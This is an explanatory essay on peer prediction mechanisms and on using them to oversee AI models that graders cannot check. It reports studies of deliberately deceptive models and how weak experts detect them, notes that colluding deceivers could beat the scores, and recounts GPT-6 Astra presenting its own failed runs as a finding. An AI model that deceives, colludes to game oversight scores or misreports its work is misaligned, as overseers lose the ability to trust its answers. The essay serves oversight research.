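*Trick or Treat* describes the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction mechanism, which Gao, Mao and colleagues ran in 2014. Nearly 2,000 people played a game about Halloween candy in groups of three or four, for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, everyone in a group received a piece of candy from the same unseen house and told a clown what kind it was. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and the rest of the candy was gummy bears. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier reports.

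The researchers tried four payment rules. Any rule that compares each player with only one other has an uninformative equilibrium, where players' reports reveal nothing about what they know, that pays more than honesty. With four players, they could make it unprofitable for everyone to say the same thing.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if players coordinate | Games that ended in coordination | Games that ended in honesty |
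|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | 5% |
| Agreeing on either candy pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| One player must disagree | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for one | Under 5% | 0% |
| Full agreement pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | 0% |

Under the first two rules, many groups learned to coordinate without speaking. Under the second rule, they settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy, even though M&M's paid the same. The last two rules mostly prevented coordination but didn't produce honest groups. More than half of the players under the third rule answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do.

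A separate group played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds were honest in every round. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when honesty takes no more effort than lying. People on flat pay couldn't earn more by lying, but they also couldn't see anyone else's reports, so the comparison changed more than the payments. Lehmann adds that the game made cheating unusually easy, because players kept the same partners for many rounds and had a table showing what each answer would earn. An organizer could assign new partners each time. Flat pay might also do worse where finding the answer takes work.

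### Whether truth-telling incentives help

Gao, Mao and colleagues found only one earlier experiment on these incentives, a 2012 survey of American psychologists about questionable research practices. Of the 5,964 who received it, 2,155 responded. The researchers promised everyone a donation to charity. In one group, the size of the donation depended on the truth serum's scores, and the researchers told its members that honest answers would increase it.

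| Practice | Admitted with an ordinary donation | Admitted with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Leaving some measured outcomes out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the first two increases were statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices. The effect was generally larger for practices that the psychologists found harder to defend, as one would expect if people were hiding them. But nobody could check the answers, so the researchers had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty.

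Weaver and Prelec removed this uncertainty by asking people whether they recognized names and terms, a third of which were made up. In their first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. Some learned that the third of participants with the best truth-serum scores would win $25 each, while the others had a one-in-three chance of winning the same prize by lottery. The truth-serum group claimed to recognize fewer made-up items than the lottery group and about as many real ones. This was true even when the researchers paid everyone 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognize.

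Lehmann argues that most such studies test a simpler method, which is to tell people that honesty pays and rely on them believing it. This can work without the organizer calculating any scores. The claim can also be false, and Lehmann cites a study in which honest people did not earn the most. Still, the simple method often helps. In another experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would hypothetically donate 77% of their earnings, but gave only 44% when the donation was real. Telling people that honesty would pay lowered the hypothetical figure to 47%.

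Weaver and Prelec found better evidence for the scoring itself in an experiment where they didn't explain the payments at all. People saw their scores during the survey and claimed to recognize fewer made-up items as it progressed. They seem to have learned from this feedback that false claims lowered their scores.

An experiment on peer betting, a related method, tested whether such rewards encourage effort. Participants tried to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one, and they could do an extra unpaid task to see a marble drawn from it. Lehmann reports that people did more of these tasks when they bet on each other's answers than when they received flat pay, but fewer than when they bet on the true box. The researchers fully explained the payments and never said that honesty was best. The result supports the idea that peer-based rewards can help when information takes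 effort to get, a situation the candy game did not test. But in another study, a similar method had no effect on honesty.

### When peers share a cheaper signal

The experiments gave people one piece of information per question. In practice, people often have several, and some take much less effort to get than others. A student grading a classmate's essay can judge its argument or just glance at its length. If all the graders score essays by length, they will agree without having read them.

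Subtracting chance agreement does not prevent this. Graders who grade by length give different grades to different essays, so their answers look informative. Kong and Schoenebeck describe an example in which half the essays are good, half are well written and half are long. Whether an essay is well written matches whether it is good in 80% of cases, while length is unrelated to both. A careful reader judges an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, and a quick look reveals whether it is well written 90% of the time. Everyone can see the length. The table shows what happens if all the graders base their grades on the same feature.

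| Basis for the grade | How often two graders agree | Average multi-task payment | How often one grader is right about quality | How often a majority of ten is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 0.08 | 70% | 90% |
| Writing | 82% | 0.32 | 74% | 80% |
| Length | 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

Graders earn about six times as much by following length as by following quality, even though length gives the teacher no useful information. Mutual-information payments rank the three features in the same order, because graders' answers are most closely related when they all follow length.

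How well an essay is written is a slightly better guide to its quality than one careful reading. But ten graders who all judge by the writing make the same mistake on every well-written bad essay, so adding graders hardly helps. Careful readers make separate mistakes, most of which cancel out in a group of ten. Peer prediction payments still favor judging by the writing, even though it makes the group's verdict worse.

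Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this problem affects every mechanism that relies only on people's answers and doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. Under any such mechanism, in some situations everyone does better by reporting a signal that is easy to observe than by reporting the harder one that the organizer wants. If graders' impressions of the handwriting agree exactly as often as their judgments of quality do, the two sets of grades have the same statistical pattern and earn the same payments, but judging the handwriting takes less work.

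This objection is more serious than the original one about uninformative equilibria. People who want to say heads every time have to agree on heads first, and the organizer can easily notice that they all gave the same answer. Graders who base their grades on length don't need to coordinate in advance, and their grades vary just as honest grades would.

### Spot checks and asking for the cheap answer

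Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend having a trusted person grade some of the essays. Suppose a teaching assistant always judges quality correctly, and a student earns $20 for matching the assistant's grade on a checked essay and a flat fee on the rest. Reading carefully instead of going by length raises the chance of a match from 50% to 70%, which adds $4 to the student's expected pay for a checked essay. If the student needs an extra $1 per essay to make careful reading worth the effort, the assistant has to check at least a quarter of the essays.

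Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that, under reasonable conditions, paying for agreement on the unchecked essays never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty pay at least as well as every other equilibrium, for the mechanisms they examined. When everyone else grades by length, a student who switches to careful reading loses the payments for agreement, so the checks have to make up for that loss as well as for the effort. With a flat fee, the student can ignore what the others do. The researchers had used a system of this kind for three years in a large class and found that it worked well.

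Spot checks work only if the signal that takes more effort to get is a better guide to the truth than the easy one. In the essay example, they would stop students from grading by length. But a student who looked only at the writing would match the assistant 74% of the time, more often than a careful reader would, so the checks would reward the same shortcut that makes the group's verdict worse.

Kong and Schoenebeck propose also asking for the answer someone would give with little effort. They assume that people who know more can also predict what people who know less would say. For example, someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa probably also knows that most people would say Florida. A grader could report both a judgment of quality and the grade that a quick look at the writing would suggest. The organizer can then pay more for the judgment of quality and count only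 the agreement that the low-effort answers don't explain.

In the essay example, careful readers agree about quality 58% of the time. Among well-written essays alone, they would agree 53% of the time by chance, so their agreement exceeds chance by 5 percentage points. Once the organizer had accounted for length and writing, grades based on either would earn nothing extra. But the organizer has to know which signals are easy to get and which are valuable, or collect enough answers to learn this. Graders can still profit from a shortcut the organizer has missed.

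Both solutions are harder to apply to long-run forecasts. Students don't know which essays the assistant will check, but forecasters can usually tell which questions will resolve. They could work hard on a question about next year and repeat a published figure for the risk of extinction. The organizer could ask for the published figure separately and pay only for agreement beyond it, but this would still reward any other mistakes the forecasters shared.

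## Models judging models on questions no one can check

An advanced AI model may know more than the people and models that grade it. Every question that the model gets right and the reference gets wrong then counts against the model. AI safety researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight. It affects proofs and computer code as well as forecasts. Computers can check many proofs, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then.

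A developer who can't check a model's answers can compare them with a stronger model's, compare them with those of similarly capable models, or have a weaker model judge them. A stronger model is usually the best choice, because its errors matter less when it is much more accurate than the models it grades. But no stronger model exists for grading the most capable one, so its developer has to rely on weaker or similarly capable models.

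### How a weaker judge ranks stronger models

The simplest kind of model judge answers each question itself and marks another model's answer as correct if the two match. Suppose the judge gets 80% of questions right, and a more accurate model always gets right every question that a less accurate one does. Suppose also that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

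| Model's true accuracy | Matches where both are right | Matches where both are wrong | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 12% | 72% |
| 80% | 80% | 12% | 92% |
| 90% | 80% | 6% | 86% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

The judge correctly ranks models that are no better than itself, but it grades each one 12 points too high. Among better models, the ranking reverses, and a perfect model gets a lower grade than one that is wrong 10% of the time.

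In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar distortion in real data. They took the most accurate model from each company on a public leaderboard and used its answers to grade the other models. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. They recommend measuring this error separately for each pair of judge and model, using questions with known answers.

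A judge that reads a model's reasoning may do better, because recognizing a good argument is often easier than finding one. But it may do worse if the model argues convincingly for a false answer.

### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts the others

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* uses peer prediction so that no model has to decide whether an answer is correct. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. One participant's answer is the source and another's is the target. A separate model predicts the target with and without seeing the source. This model is called the expert, although it can be much weaker than the participants. The source earns

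log P(target | source) − log P(target),

where P(target) is the probability the expert gives to the target's answer without seeing the source's, and P(target | source) is the probability it gives after seeing it. Higher scores are better here. If the source's answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, the source earns 0.92. If it misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's final score is its average as a source.

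The answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long because they include the participants' reasoning. The researchers first show the expert three other questions with both participants' answers, so that it can learn how the answers are related. They then show it the new question and the source's answer, and calculate the probability that the expert would write the target's answer word for word. They repeat the calculation without any of the source's answers.

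The method assumes that better-informed participants make better sources. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often see where others will go wrong, so their answer can help the expert predict the target's answer whether it is right or wrong. But an answer from someone who misses the trick can't help the expert predict what a better solver will write.

### What the theorems guarantee

The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. It also proves that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. This follows from the data processing inequality, because an honest source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and distorting an answer can't increase that.

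Two people who each flip the coin from earlier sections earn 0.066 on average if they report honestly. As with other mutual-information payments, they would earn zero if both always said heads, and the same 0.066 if both always reported the opposite of what they saw.

Honesty here means reporting your own answer, whether or not it is correct. If all the participants believe the same falsehood, the theorem shows only that they have no reason to hide it. The theorem also doesn't rule out low-effort signals such as the length of an essay, because it covers only distortions of an answer that a participant already has.

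Models trained on different data may not share the same beliefs. A further theorem lets beliefs differ, but assumes that the participants and experts are random draws from one population and that their beliefs don't differ too much. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

16(I + L)/ε × log((I + L)/ε + k/δ).

Here, I is the limit on how much information one participant's answer can give about another's, and L is the limit on how far two members of the population can disagree about the probability of an answer. Both are on a log scale. There are k possible answers, ε is the most anyone can gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

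If a question has four possible answers and everyone always gives each at least a 1% chance, I and L are each at most about 4.6. To limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula then requires about 7,500 participants and 7,500 experts. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why the paper's experiments succeeded with as few as two participants and one expert. The expert was also often far weaker than the participants, so it was hardly a random draw from the same population.

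### Restoring accuracy after deceptive training

The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and general knowledge. They rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the models had to answer in their own words, and used the known answers only to check the results.

To test whether the scores could be used to train a model, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which they had told to deceive, and scored the answers with an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters. They paired the best- and worst-scoring answers to each question. Training the deceptive model on 120,000 of these pairs made it more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring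 ones and less likely to write answers like the lower-scoring ones.

The model regained most of its lost accuracy. Peer prediction also worked better than training on the direct judgments of either the same tiny model or one with 7 billion parameters. But it had little effect on models that nobody had trained to deceive. The rewards therefore seem to have brought back knowledge the model already had, with little sign that they taught it anything new.

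### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

In another set of tests, the researchers told some copies of a model to be informative and other copies of the same model to give false but extremely convincing answers. They then checked how well the peer prediction score and a model judge's direct rating from 1 to 10 each identified the honest copies.

Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally improved as the gap grew. The paper's explanation is that a strong expert can mostly work out the target's answer without the source, while a weak expert depends on the source, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a misleading one hurts it more.

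The advantage of weak experts was not consistent, though. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions when the expert had 0.36 billion parameters and the participants had 3 billion, but on only 44% when the expert had 3 billion and the participants had 7 billion. It outscored the deceptive copy on 81% when the expert was the larger model, with 7 billion parameters to the participants' 1.5 billion.

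Detecting deception is also easier than detecting honest mistakes. The next table shows how strongly each kind of score correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
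| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get worse peer prediction scores than wrong ones. The best direct judge also beat the best peer prediction expert, so peer prediction has a clear advantage over direct judging only when every trustworthy judge is much weaker than the models being graded.

Comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome explains only a small part of why the correlations are low, though the paper gives it as the reason. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and exceeded 0.5 exactly when the answer was correct, the correlation would still be 0.87.

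Averaging over whole subjects gives a higher overall correlation of 0.50. The correlation is about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method seems to work best where answers follow from structured reasoning. Forecasts about politics or war may be more like questions in the fields where it failed.

A developer can choose an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, as the paper suggests. This works only if the expert does equally well on questions that nobody can check. Correcting grades from a resolved sample has the same difficulty.

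### When half the participants deceive

Most of the deceptive models in these tests were following instructions to deceive. For a more realistic test, the researchers also used a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. Weak experts again identified it better than strong ones did. But none of these models had learned to deceive in a way that earned good peer prediction scores, as a model trained on those scores for long enough might.

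The appendix varies the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but when there were two or three, the deceivers scored better. In those cases the expert was often predicting a deceptive answer, and seeing another deceptive answer helped it more than seeing an honest one.

An expert of 0.36 billion parameters did better. With it, honest participants still scored higher when two of the four participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. Switching one participant from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same lowered its score on the whole, even when most of the others were deceptive.

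Each of these participants was only following its own instructions, so they weren't coordinating. If models agreed on a false story in advance, their answers would be easier to predict from one another, and the theorems don't cover collusion. Copies of one model might not need to communicate, because they would tend to invent the same story. If a developer used several copies of a new model as peers, they could all be honest or all be dishonest.

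### Why the scores don't calibrate probabilities

Peer prediction can rank models, but it can't show whether events a model gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Suppose several models forecast a long list of small risks, and each reports double its honest estimate, so that 1% becomes 2%. Once the expert has learned this pattern from examples, it can predict one model's doubled forecasts from another's as well as it could the honest ones, so the scores stay the same.

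The paper presents the scores as relative. A developer can use them to decide whether a new model is better than the last one, or combine many comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. The official in the first section could learn that one model's answers are generally more informative than another's, but not whether the risk of extinction is closer to 7% or 13%, because both models could exaggerate it.

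### How often models make the same mistakes

Models are more useful as a check on each other when they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured how often language models make the same ones. On one leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

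Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or were built on the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The researchers' figures imply that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time on the first leaderboard. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

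These numbers probably overstate how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who have never met would often choose the same one. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both know the correct answer also count as making the same mistake. But neither explanation makes agreement between models more reliable evidence.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes matched job descriptions, a task closer to giving a probability. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's. For typical pairs of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, averaging any number of equally accurate models would reduce the average squared error by at most 35%, whereas averaging two models with independent errors would halve it. The true correlation may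 be lower, because an odd rating by the human counts as an error that all the models share.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that accounts for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. The measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

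where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. Two such models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree about 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree 88% of the time, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36.

The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others on 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it. Part of the reason is that accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks were still correlated (0.35 to 0.65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).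 Excluding a judge's own answers, as some leaderboards do, therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Similarity between models also matters when developers train them without correct answers. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model is trained on a weaker model's answers and can become more accurate than the weaker model. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models on 15 sets of questions and found that the strong model improved more when it differed more from the weak one. A weak model can therefore be a useful supervisor despite its mistakes, especially if it has information that the strong model lacks. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, which makes it harder to find a supervisor that differs from the strong model.

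### Whether models prefer their own work

A model that judges its own output may repeat the mistakes it made in producing it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models would have had to find fault with their own work to grade it fairly.

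*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round of the same tests in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Human graders recognized the mistake, but a model that misread the failures while writing the report could easily misread them again while grading it.

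Earlier studies found that models acting as judges tend to favor their own output, but this may be partly because that output is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) points out that these studies mostly used open-ended tasks such as conversation and summarizing, where bias is hard to separate from a real difference in quality. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer isn't necessarily biased, since it may not know the right answer. A fairer test compares its preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for another model's equally wrong answer.

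Models' bias toward their own output may be small when the correct answer is easy to verify. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four models write drafts under instructions that a simple program could check. When the program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it, the model had to accept or reject the edit. The models showed little or no tendency to defend their own text. A model can often check such an edit itself but can't check a long-run forecast, so the result is only weak evidence that models would judge their own forecasts fairly.

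### Checking a model against itself

In a consistency check, an evaluator asks a model several related questions and checks whether its probabilities fit together. For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1. The check requires no reference or judge. The evaluator has to understand how the questions are related but doesn't have to know anything about the answers, which makes these checks attractive for overseeing a model that can answer questions the evaluator can't.

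Paleka and Sudhir calculate how much a trader could profit from a contradiction by imagining an automated market whose starting prices are the model's probabilities. A trader who changes the price of an event from p to p′ gains log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives 60% both to an event and to its opposite, and the trader moves both prices to 50%. The trader loses 0.182 on the statement that proves true and gains 0.223 on the one that proves false, for a certain profit of 0.041.

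If the model gives the event a probability of p and its opposite a probability of q, the largest certain profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and allow a profit of 0.010, which Paleka and Sudhir use as the threshold for failing a check. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but they allow a profit of 0.057.

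The threshold can still be too lenient for catastrophes. If a model gives a disaster a 0.1% chance of happening and a 99% chance of not happening, the second answer implies a 1% chance of disaster, ten times the first. But the certain profit is 0.0047, so the model passes. An evaluator who cares about small risks needs to lower the threshold or compare the implied risks directly.

Paleka and Sudhir tested ten kinds of consistency check on forecasters built from eight language models. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 they generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. The table shows how strongly inconsistency on some of the checks correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

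| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The most familiar check, whether a forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, was one of the least reliable. On the news questions, forecasters whose answers came closer to 100% were slightly less accurate. The check on conditional probabilities did much better, perhaps because it is harder to pass without thinking about how the two events are related. To pass it, a forecaster who gives a party a 40% chance of winning, and its main bill a 50% chance of passing if the party wins, must give a 20% chance to both happening.

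The combined checks did slightly better than a general knowledge test, whose error rate correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. A different way of measuring inconsistency raised the combined checks' correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. But with so few forecasters and so many checks, some of the highest correlations may be due to luck. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that making a given model more consistent would improve its forecasts.

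Paleka and Sudhir tried this by asking a model related questions and adjusting its answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or pass other checks more often. A model can pass several checks by answering 50% to everything, including the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Rewarding consistency alone might produce a model that does something similar, although using many kinds of check would make this harder.

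An inconsistency proves that a model has made an error and sets a minimum for its size. If a model gives 60% both to an event and to its opposite, the two answers must miss the true probabilities by a total of at least 20 percentage points. Their average squared error is therefore at least 0.01. If the answers add up to 100%, the minimum is zero, but the actual error could still be large. A model that greatly overestimates how fast technology advances could give consistent forecasts about every new invention and be wrong about all of them.

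The questions in this test resolved within a few months, so the results may not apply to long-run forecasts. Paleka and Sudhir have also published 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those questions resolve, evaluators can test whether the models that were most consistent in advance were also the most accurate over several years.
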